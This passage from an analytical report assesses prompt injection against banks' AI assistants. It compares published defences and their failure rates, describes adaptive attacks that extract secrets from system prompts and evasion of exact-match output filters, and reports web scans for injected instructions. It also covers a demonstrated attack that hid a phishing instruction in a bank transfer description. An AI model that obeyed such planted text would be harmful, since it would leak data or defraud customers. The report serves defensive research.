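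$$a\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]$$

Laboratory experiments can estimate only *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With a *p* of 1% and 100 attempts per targeted firm, the share of firms that suffer at least one successful attack is 63% if criminals target every firm, 6% if they target one in ten, and zero if they target none.

The formula at least gives the number of attempts needed to successfully attack "nearly half" of firms. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the rate FinVault measured for Qwen3-Max, criminals could successfully attack 45% of firms by making one attempt at each of 90% of them. At a 1% success rate, they would need about 60 attempts at every firm, and at the 0.2% measured for Opus 5, about 300. The last two numbers are probably too low because real attempts aren't independent. Causing leaks at that many firms would take even more attempts, because a successful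 attack may not reveal any proprietary information.

If failed attempts count as attacks, the share of firms attacked is *a*, which does not depend on *p*. Even a perfect measurement of how often attacks succeed would therefore not help estimate *a*.

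## Experiments that test defences

A bank can make its assistant less likely to follow a hostile instruction, or it can limit the damage if it does. Researchers test both kinds of defence on simulated tasks, measuring how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the assistant still completes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, have defeated many published defences that looked strong on fixed tests. Most of the results below come from fixed tests, so they probably overstate the protection a bank would get against a determined attacker.

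*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The agent has to change its plan during every task, and some of the outside text contains instructions it should follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the older benchmark with the simulated bank account, require a change of plan. The table shows results for eight of the defences, all tested on OpenAI's GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

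| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| ProtectAI | Screens outside text | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PromptGuard2 | Screens outside text | 60% | 21% | 27% |
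| Tool Filter | Removes tools | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Checks each action | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues focused on older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack used in the tests. The differences between defences are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

### Marking untrusted text

The defence that requires the least computation puts markers around outside text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the real task last. Neither method needs a second model or makes the agent much less useful.

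Delimiters that mark untrusted text don't add much security. Spotlighting did best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it reduced the attack success rate from 12% to 4%, but on the open model Llama 3.3 70B the rate rose from 12% to 15%. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also found negligible security gains from delimiters. Like role labels, delimiters are only tokens that the model can ignore.

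### Training models to rank sources

Training has produced better results. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, the success rate of human testers' attacks fell from 1.5% to 0.4% per attempt. Testers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

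Training can improve small models too. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SecAlign training reduced the attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.1% to 1.4% on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There are only 16 of these tasks, and the model completed 4 (25%) both before and after the training. With the paper's own training method, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, but the model completed 7 tasks (44%).

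The main weakness of training is that it may not protect models against unfamiliar attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes new test cases that combine properties of attacks in ways that existing benchmarks don't cover. The larger SecAlign model failed on 17.5% of them, the same rate as an undefended model. (The percentages suggest that there were only 40 cases.) Guo and colleagues trained a second model to attack their improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate rose gradually during training.

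### Screening inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can read each document before the main model does and block anything that looks like an attack. ProtectAI's classifier stopped nearly every attack in AgentDyn, but the agent couldn't complete any tasks because the classifier also blocked instructions the agent needed. PromptGuard2 blocked less, but it missed most of the attacks. When it detected one, it discarded the whole document, including the information the user wanted.

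Deleting only the suspicious passage works better. PromptArmor, a research method unrelated to the security company of that name, uses a language model to do this. In *The Devil is in the Context*, 7.5% of attacks succeeded against each of PromptArmor and a conventional classifier, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. But an attacker can try to fool the screening model, as with any AI filter.

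Defences can also screen a model's outputs. Guo and colleagues added a second model that checked whether each reply respected the ranking of instructions, and the share of tasks on which human testers eventually succeeded fell from 11.7% to 7.1%.

### An attacker that learns from its failures

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested how long defences last against a persistent attacker. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, noted which came closest to working, and used the results to write the next ten. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

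A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and phrases from the system prompt. The table shows how many rounds it took to reach 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 or fewer |
| Screening of inputs | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
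| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All of these defences together | Not reached in 500 |
| A filter on outputs | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these defences and the output filter | Not reached in 500 |

Short tests would have been misleading. In the first 25 rounds, the chatbot with security rules before and after the user's text leaked something in only 0.4% of attacks, and it never leaked anything worse than a phrase from the prompt.

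Deep and colleagues ran 5,000 attacks with every defence except the output filter switched on. Of these, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret. This result is more favourable to combined defences than the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke and only output filtering held.

The output filter's perfect record is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The filter blocked any reply containing an exact piece of the system prompt, and the scoring program also looked for exact matches, so a reply that spelled out a secret with spaces between the letters could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that rewording and encoding can get around exact matching. A bank could use such a filter to protect a password, but not the draft rating in the Halden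 example, because the bank can't block every reply containing the word "sell".

The test covered only direct injection. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends having defences checked by "tools like Swept AI".

### Limits on permissions

Progent limits an agent's permissions by checking each tool call against rules, such as a list of allowed recipients, that a language model writes and updates for each task. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. On the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 1.9%, while the agent continued to complete 32% of its tasks under attack.

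Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds defences of this kind, then tried an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's rules. It succeeded 3.7% of the time in banking. Across the three settings tested, it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They warn that their adaptive attack may simply have been weak.

Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. It also made the agent less useful outside banking, and it gradually blocked nearly every tool the agent needed in AgentDyn. Even perfect rules would leave some risk, because an agent that is allowed to pay a supplier can still pay that supplier the wrong amount.

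### Human approval

Many agents ask a person before they do anything risky. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into the file. The agent then asks permission to send the file, which looks ordinary and is going to the right person.

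With a conventional approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. This fell to 33% when they could see the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, and to 24% when the screen also summarised what the action would do. With so few volunteers, it is uncertain whether adding the summary helped. The extra information took longer to read, raising the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

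Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a bank's customers would see. If one request in 1,000 were hostile and people behaved as they did with the best screen, they would refuse about 140 legitimate requests for every hostile one. In practice, people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, found 80 in which approval was automatic, often because users didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Letting agents act freely inside a sealed-off area can help, but only if someone has set the boundary correctly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this reduced the prompts in its coding tool by 84%.

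Approval also fails if a hijacked agent writes the description that the person reads. European payment rules deal with a similar problem by tying the customer's approval code to the payee and amount on the screen, so that changing either cancels the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) applied this idea to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*, using ordinary software that the agent couldn't alter to fill in the approval screen from the action itself. The 15 language models they used as approvers caught 98% of attacks with this screen and 30% when the agent described its own action. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how many attacks customers would catch.

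### CaMeL and separation by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. For example, if a customer asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill in their inbox, that model is not given the text of the emails.

1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the bill, extracts the payee and amount, and sends the money.
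2. Special software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the bill and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the bill. It has no tools and can only return values in the format the program asks for, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Anything derived from the bill inherits the bill's tags.
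5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security rules, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the customer.

An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a second payment, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter opened the bill. But it might trick the quarantined model into returning a thief's account number. The tags and rules are there to catch this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension that checks the whole program before it runs, give a suitable rule for payments:

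$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\bigr)$$

**AG** means "at every step of every possible run", and a value is tainted if it comes from untrusted text. In words, the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. This rule would also block payment of the genuine electricity bill, so a bank would need to exempt known payees or ask the customer for approval.

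CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

CaMeL doesn't protect the text the agent writes, such as a summary of a hostile document. Its designers also demonstrated side channels that let an attacker infer private data from the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error. Someone also has to write and maintain the security policies. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, while acknowledging that it built on his own two-model proposal. He was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

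### Later tests of CaMeL

The 77% depends heavily on the tasks. CaMeL completed no tasks in AgentDyn, because a program written in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds while it works. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which of the planned steps the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to click.

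CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on a set of professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 22 percentage points on average, but by only 13 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Researchers found a gap in CaMeL's guarantee when several agents work together. In their example, one agent read a database of job applicants, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent that sent messages. The messaging agent treated whatever the coordinator sent as a trusted request, so when the summary carried an instruction hidden in the database, it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection, but without security rules.

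Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by passing outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channel. But most of the 12.9% came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL would protect the best current models.

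### A payment assistant with several layers

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club asks the bank's AI assistant to refund members who paid the March fee twice. The assistant has to read payment references to find the duplicates, and it can draft transfers for the treasurer to approve. An attacker sends the club a penny and writes an instruction in the payment reference. The instruction might be to draft an extra £2,000 payment to the attacker, divert a member's refund to another account, or warn the treasurer about fraud and give a fake helpline number.

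| Layer | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around references | Some simple instructions | Most attacks by someone who keeps trying |
| A model trained to rank sources | Most instructions of all three kinds | Occasional successes, especially with unfamiliar attacks |
| A classifier that screens references | Instructions that resemble known attacks | New wordings, and the loss of some honest references |
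| An output filter that removes phone numbers other than the bank's | The fake helpline number | A number written in words, and both payment attacks |
| Refunds only to the account that paid, up to the amount paid | The extra payment and the diverted refund | Refunds that the club doesn't owe, and the fake warning |
| Approval on a screen filled in by the bank's software | Wrong payees and amounts that the treasurer notices | Those the treasurer misses, and the fake warning |
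| CaMeL | The extra payment | The diverted refund unless a rule covers it, and the fake warning |

The limit on refunds gives the most protection for the least effort, and it needs no AI. But the bank couldn't apply the limit to every transfer if the club also paid new suppliers through the assistant.

Without that limit, the bank would depend more on layers that each fail some of the time. Suppose attackers send 1,000 references asking for the extra payment. The model would obey 5% of them, the classifier misses 20%, and the treasurer approves 24% of the hostile drafts, the lowest rate in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the layers fail independently, then

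$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.24 \approx 2$$

attacks succeed. But a wording that fools the model may well fool the classifier too. If the classifier misses all 50 of the references that the model would obey, 12 attacks succeed, as many as without the classifier. Extra layers can even do harm. Guo and colleagues found that some simple add-ons, which had helped the original GPT-5-Mini, made the trained version less secure.

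Even with every layer in place, a member who paid once could add an instruction to count the payment as a duplicate. The refund would go to the right account for a plausible amount, so the treasurer would catch it only by checking the list of payments. The fake warning could cost the club much more, because a treasurer who believed it and rang the number might send the club's savings to the fraudster without using the assistant.

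## Web scans, traffic records and official incident reports

Laboratory tests can't measure how many attackers are active, but some attackers leave their instructions on public web pages, where researchers can look for them.

### Injections on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases they had compiled as typical of prompt injection, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that find servers ordinary web crawlers can miss.

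Many of the matches came from tutorials and news stories that only quoted such phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. This left 15,387 of the 31,206 matches, or about half. Most were near-copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

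In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages on only 285 hosts contained an injection, or about one page in 124,000. A bank's research assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would open one of these about every four months. But assistants don't choose pages at random, and an attacker who knows which pages an assistant reads can plant text there. The figure therefore measures how common injections are on the web, not the risk to any one bank.

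Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into six purposes. Some injections have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | A demand for random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | A ban on reusing personal profiles or training on the text |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | A request that any AI filling in a form include a telltale word |
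| Unclear | 2,632 | A new task with no obvious aim |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | A request for praise of a product or a job candidate |
| Stealing data | 13 | A request for the system prompt or for secrets |

Many of the people who put injections on web pages are defending their sites against AI. The site's own operator had planted 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Some of the disruptive injections may also be defensive, because site owners who don't want bots copying their sites can feed the bots nonsense. If a firm classified every injected instruction its assistant encountered as an attack, its count would therefore include many copyright notices.

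The 13 attempts at data theft come closest to the claim about proprietary information. Nine were requests for the system prompt and four were requests for secrets, and customer support assistants were the main targets. The requests were crude and direct, unlike the hidden instruction in the Halden example, which specified exactly what to take and where to send it.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the same 100 pages in four formats, which made 5,200 runs.

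| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The paper's conclusions give 0.2% to 1.1% as the range for larger models, but in its detailed results those figures are averages for all 13 models.

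The rates for HTML code and full responses were low partly because these inputs were often too long for the model to process. Without the failed runs, the rates would be about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think the code helps the model resist injections because it shows that someone hid the text. The bank's software in the Halden example removed that clue when it extracted white text from a white background.

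The test counted an injection as successful even if its effect was harmless, such as making the model write a summary in German. The models had no tools and no private data, so the results don't show how often a web page could make a bank's agent leak anything. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

### What a web scan misses

The search covered only known phrases, mostly in English. Serious attackers have good reason to avoid those phrases, because security filters also look for them. Websites can also show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

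Where a study searches matters even more for banks, because a scan of public pages can't find instructions in emails, loan applications, supplier invoices or payment references, where an attacker would most likely target a particular bank. The study found comparatively few injections on banking websites, but where an injection is planted doesn't show whom it is aimed at.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would not receive them. The count therefore includes many injections that could not affect an ordinary assistant. It also misses an unknown number of more effective ones.

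Google ran a similar search and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known phrases in several editions of Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to boost a business in AI recommendations, traps for bots, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Many of the malicious attempts seemed to be experiments by individual website owners, and Google didn't find significant numbers of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

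The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase doesn't show how common such pages are. In Khodayari and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection, so a large share of what a scan finds is old.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42 in March 2026, is more alarming and describes attackers as actively using indirect injection as a weapon. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block harmful web pages. Among the injections that the company's systems detected, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). A few pages contained instructions meant to make a visitor's AI agent spend money, in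 one case by sending $5,000 to the attacker's account with an online payment service.

These percentages are shares of detected injections, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages they are based on. A security company's detection systems may also pick up more dangerous pages than a general web archive contains. Unit 42's main example is a scam advertisement with instructions to approve it, but the company knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, also found both harmless and malicious injections.

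The payment attempts mostly threaten customers who let agents shop for them, not banks' own information.

### What Netskope and Zscaler count

Security companies that handle customers' internet traffic, such as Netskope and Zscaler, have data specifically on financial firms. They check requests from employees' computers to outside services, including chatbots, and can block them. Their reports contain large numbers about AI in finance that are easy to mistake for attack counts.

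Netskope analysed traffic from some of its financial customers between February 2025 and February 2026. Its main figures on AI risk cover data policy violations, which typically occur when an employee tries to send a chatbot information that the firm's rules forbid sharing.

| Data involved | Share of violations in generative AI apps |
|---|---|
| Regulated data, such as customers' financial details | 59% |
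| Intellectual property | 20% |
| Source code | 11% |
| Passwords and API keys | 9% |

Intellectual property and source code make up 31% of the violations, so proprietary information does end up in chatbots, or would without the controls. But this figure doesn't show how many firms had such violations, and the violations can happen without an attacker. The table would include the clerk who pastes customer records into a chatbot to reconcile them, but probably not the analyst whose assistant leaks a draft rating, because a web address containing the word "sell" and a number doesn't look like regulated data.

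Netskope's figures suggest that accidental leaks may be getting easier to control. The share of AI users in finance with personal AI accounts fell from 76% to 36% over the year, while the share using employer-managed accounts rose from 33% to 79%. The shift to managed accounts does little to stop prompt injection, because an approved assistant often has more access to the firm's files than a personal chatbot, which makes it a better target.

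Zscaler's *Financial Services Remains the Most AI-Driven Sector* covers 989.3 billion AI transactions in 2025. Finance and insurance accounted for 23.3% of them, more than any other industry, and for 39.1% of those that were blocked. We can use these two shares to compare how often firms blocked AI traffic in finance and elsewhere:

$$\frac{39.1 / 23.3}{60.9 / 76.7} \approx 2.1$$

Transactions in finance were about twice as likely to be blocked as those in other industries. The most likely reason is stricter rules, since banks have more regulated data and often forbid whole categories of AI tools. In Netskope's data, the apps that financial firms blocked most often were ZeroGPT (46% of organisations) and DeepSeek (44%). If a bank bans DeepSeek and then blocks 10,000 requests to it, those blocks reflect the bank's policy rather than attacks on the bank.

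Both companies sell the controls that their reports recommend, and neither measured prompt injection. Zscaler's two-page brochure still follows its figures on blocked traffic with an offer of protection against prompt injection. The commercial interest doesn't make the traffic counts wrong, and measuring what employees' computers do avoids errors from respondents who misunderstand a survey question.

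### Incident reports in the European Union

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report major computer incidents to their national regulators. Firms must submit a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one, with the causes, normally within another month.

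The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisory bodies, published the first annual count in June 2026 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, which implies about 18,800 firms. Most incidents were ordinary breakdowns, and only 10% were related to cybersecurity. Of the techniques used in the cybersecurity incidents, 33% were attacks that flood a website with traffic, and 31% were theft or manipulation of data, including identity theft.

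The report gives no figure for prompt injection. But even if every cybersecurity incident had been a prompt injection, and each had hit a different firm, the share of firms affected would be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 3{,}383}{18{,}800} \approx 1.8\%$$

Adding the roughly 15% of incidents still awaiting a final report would raise this only slightly. The strict version of the claim, that nearly half of firms have lost proprietary information this way, could fit these figures only if most of the leaks were too small to report or went unnoticed.

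Another European figure is much higher. In a European Banking Authority questionnaire from autumn 2025, cited by the European Supervisory Authorities, 28% of the responding banks had suffered at least one successful cyber attack that became a major incident, down from 35% in the previous round. The gap could exist because the respondents were mainly large banks, which would have more incidents each than the thousands of small firms under DORA, or because firms underreport. Although the 28% covers every kind of cyber attack, it is still well below "nearly half".

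DORA's form makes prompt injection hard to count. The attack techniques that a firm can select, listed on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, include phishing, ransomware, data theft, website defacement and attacks through a supplier. The list doesn't include prompt injection or any other attack on an AI system. A firm could choose "other" and write in prompt injection, but if the attack made a bank's assistant leak customer data, the bank could just as correctly choose data theft. Its report would then be counted with other data thefts.

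The form is better suited to recording whether an incident exposed proprietary information. When an incident involves data loss, firms must say whether the data belonged to clients or to the firm itself, and they may add whether it was commercially confidential. The final report must also describe how any malicious action worked. Regulators could therefore use these descriptions to count prompt injections that exposed proprietary information, but no authority appears to have published such a count.

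The number of incidents would also differ from the number of attacks, because each affected firm files its own report. One injection that reached 40 banks through a shared supplier could be counted as 40 incidents. Third parties were responsible for 29% of all major incidents in 2025, and many banks buy their models from the same few companies.

The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that the low number of cybersecurity incidents shows firms' defences work. That is plausible for attacks that take a website offline, because customers notice immediately, but less convincing for quiet leaks through an AI assistant, which a firm has to detect before it can report.

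### Disclosure to US investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules are meant to inform investors rather than supervisors. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effects in its own words, so disclosures have no standard category for prompt injection or any other cause.

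Unlike reports under DORA, these filings are public, and anyone can search them for the term. But few prompt injections would be material to a large bank. A trader could make a lot of money from a stolen draft rating without noticeably affecting the bank's profits. Many brokers and fintechs aren't publicly listed, so they don't have to file.

### The UK's rules before and after March 2027

British firms currently report incidents under a general duty to tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) anything it would reasonably expect to know. The FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* lists signs that an incident may be serious enough to report, such as a significant loss of data or unauthorised access to the firm's systems. Prompt injection fits the second sign badly, because an assistant that leaks data was authorised to read it. A firm could still report the incident as a loss of data, and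 the list isn't exhaustive.

The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out a single reporting system for the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England, under rules that take effect on 18 March 2027. An event counts as an incident only if it disrupts the firm's operations in a way that interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects data about or belonging to such a person. The firm must report an incident that threatens to cause consumers intolerable harm, or that threatens the soundness of the firm or other market participants, or the stability of the market.

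This definition largely excludes the kind of loss the claim describes. If an attacker got a bank's assistant to reveal the bank's own trading strategy, the leak would not involve any outside user's data or stop any service. The general duty to inform the FCA might still apply, but the leak would probably not appear in the new incident data.

The new system also leaves out most failed attacks. During the consultation, some firms asked the FCA to exclude near misses and set a higher threshold for data loss. The FCA agreed to exclude near misses but did not raise the threshold. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that firms needn't use the new process to report an attack they thwarted or an incident they contained before it reached a threshold.

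Under the FCA's new rules, about 90% of the firms it regulates will report incidents on a short form with ten required questions. They can classify an incident only as disruption or data loss, though they can give the cause in a written description. Larger and more important firms, including all banks, will file a longer report and update it as the incident develops. The FCA (2026) plans to review the rules two years after they take effect. It also intends to share broader findings from the data with the industry, but any findings on prompt injection would depend on what firms write in their descriptions.

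### What supervisors tell firms

FINRA addresses prompt injection most directly. Its guide for US brokers warns that the complexity of generative AI systems can make their security hard to assess thoroughly.

FINRA expects the problem of prompt injection to vary with a firm's size. Small brokers usually buy AI tools and leave security to the supplier. The supplier's standards may differ from their own, and the tools may be able to reach their other systems. Midsize firms often connect AI to sensitive data in several departments. Large firms may connect it to customer databases, trading systems and their own models, so a single attack could expose a great deal. FINRA describes what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how many brokers have been attacked.

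Other supervisors' statements in 2026 were mostly about cyber attacks in general. In March, the FCA wrote that attacks on the financial sector were becoming more frequent and more sophisticated, whereas the European Banking Authority's questionnaire had found that their volume and frequency were falling. Both could be right, since they cover different countries and periods, but neither shows a trend for prompt injection. In June, the European Supervisory Authorities urged firms to keep up with the possible use of highly capable AI tools, which seems to mean use by attackers. The Bank of England and FCA survey in October asked firms about AI-related cyber threats as a whole.

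### Why scans and incident reports don't give a rate

A web scan can find injected instructions on a page, but it can't show whether an AI system read them, whether that system belonged to a bank, or what it did next. The 15,387 injections could have caused no harm, or a few of them could have worked hundreds of times.

Incident reports have the opposite problem. They describe firms that suffered harm, but only harm that someone noticed, considered serious enough to report and traced to the right cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that prompt injection makes assistants at 200 banks leak data in one year. Half of the banks notice, a tenth of those consider the leak serious enough to report, and a fifth of the reports name prompt injection as the cause. The regulator would then be able to count

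$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2$$

cases. The regulator would also find two cases if only two banks had leaked data and both had reported it fully. In neither case would the reports show how many attacks failed, so two victims could be the result of ten attempts or ten million.

To calculate how often injections succeed, a bank would need to record the hostile text its own assistant reads and check what the assistant did in each case. The company that supplies the assistant could collect the same information across many banks, but the reporting rules in the EU, the US and the UK don't require either of them to publish it. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of injections on the web wouldn't give a success rate, because the two are mostly unrelated. For example, a hidden instruction on a spa's website and an invoice that causes a leak at a bank are written by different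 people and have different targets.

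## Reported attacks and demonstrated flaws, case by case

A well-documented case can show what web scans and incident reports leave out, such as which text reached the model, what the model did with it and what the victim lost. Few public cases involve financial firms. Researchers demonstrated a flaw in the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch online bank, and another in Microsoft's office assistant. A player in a contest got an AI agent called Freysa to pay out $47,000. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after getting hold of one of its internal AI tools. None of these is a confirmed case of criminals using prompt injection to steal from a financial firm.

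### A two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer

Bunq has more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, attacked the assistant with a bank transfer. They sent €0.02 to a target account and put a hostile instruction in the description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the retrieval step added the description to the model's context. The model followed the instruction and showed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to reconfirm the customer's identity.

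A customer would have little reason to doubt such a message, because it comes from the bank's assistant inside the bank's app. It can also mention real transactions, even if the attacker doesn't know them, since the model can take them from the context.

Bunq already had filters. In Blue41's tests, a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one resembled ordinary transaction data and avoided the stock phrases that filters check for. The description seemed harmless by itself and became dangerous only when the assistant read it as part of a customer's question.

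This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no criminal use of the flaw. A real attacker would have needed customers' account numbers. The attack would then have worked only on customers who asked about transactions while the payment was still recent enough for the assistant to fetch, and who fell for the message. Sending two-cent payments to 10,000 customers would have cost about €200. But thousands of such payments from one account are easy to spot, and the sender's bank normally knows who holds the account, so a large campaign would probably have needed accounts in other people's names.

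Blue41 discussed several fixes with Bunq: keeping unnecessary payment descriptions out of the context, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links the assistant can show, and monitoring its replies for unusual behaviour. Blue41 says it and Bunq then jointly confirmed that the bank's measures had resolved the problem, but it doesn't specify which measures Bunq used. The choice matters because a ban on outside links would block a malicious link even if the model obeyed the payment description, but it wouldn't stop a false warning with no link, like the one in the tennis club example.

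These details come from Blue41, not the bank. Blue41 sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, which is a reason to be careful with its general advice. The attack is still plausible, because it needs only a model that reads payment descriptions and sometimes follows instructions in them.

Blue41 also has an undated version of the post that calls the bank only "a leading European bank" and gives the transfer as €0.01 in a picture caption. The rest of the text is nearly the same, so someone who found both versions could mistake this for two incidents at different banks.

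The case also gives little support to the claim about proprietary information, because the demonstrated attack used the bank's assistant to target a customer with fraud, not to reveal the bank's own research or strategies.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that works with a company's Outlook email, Word documents and Teams chats. The flaw let an outsider steal confidential data by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open.

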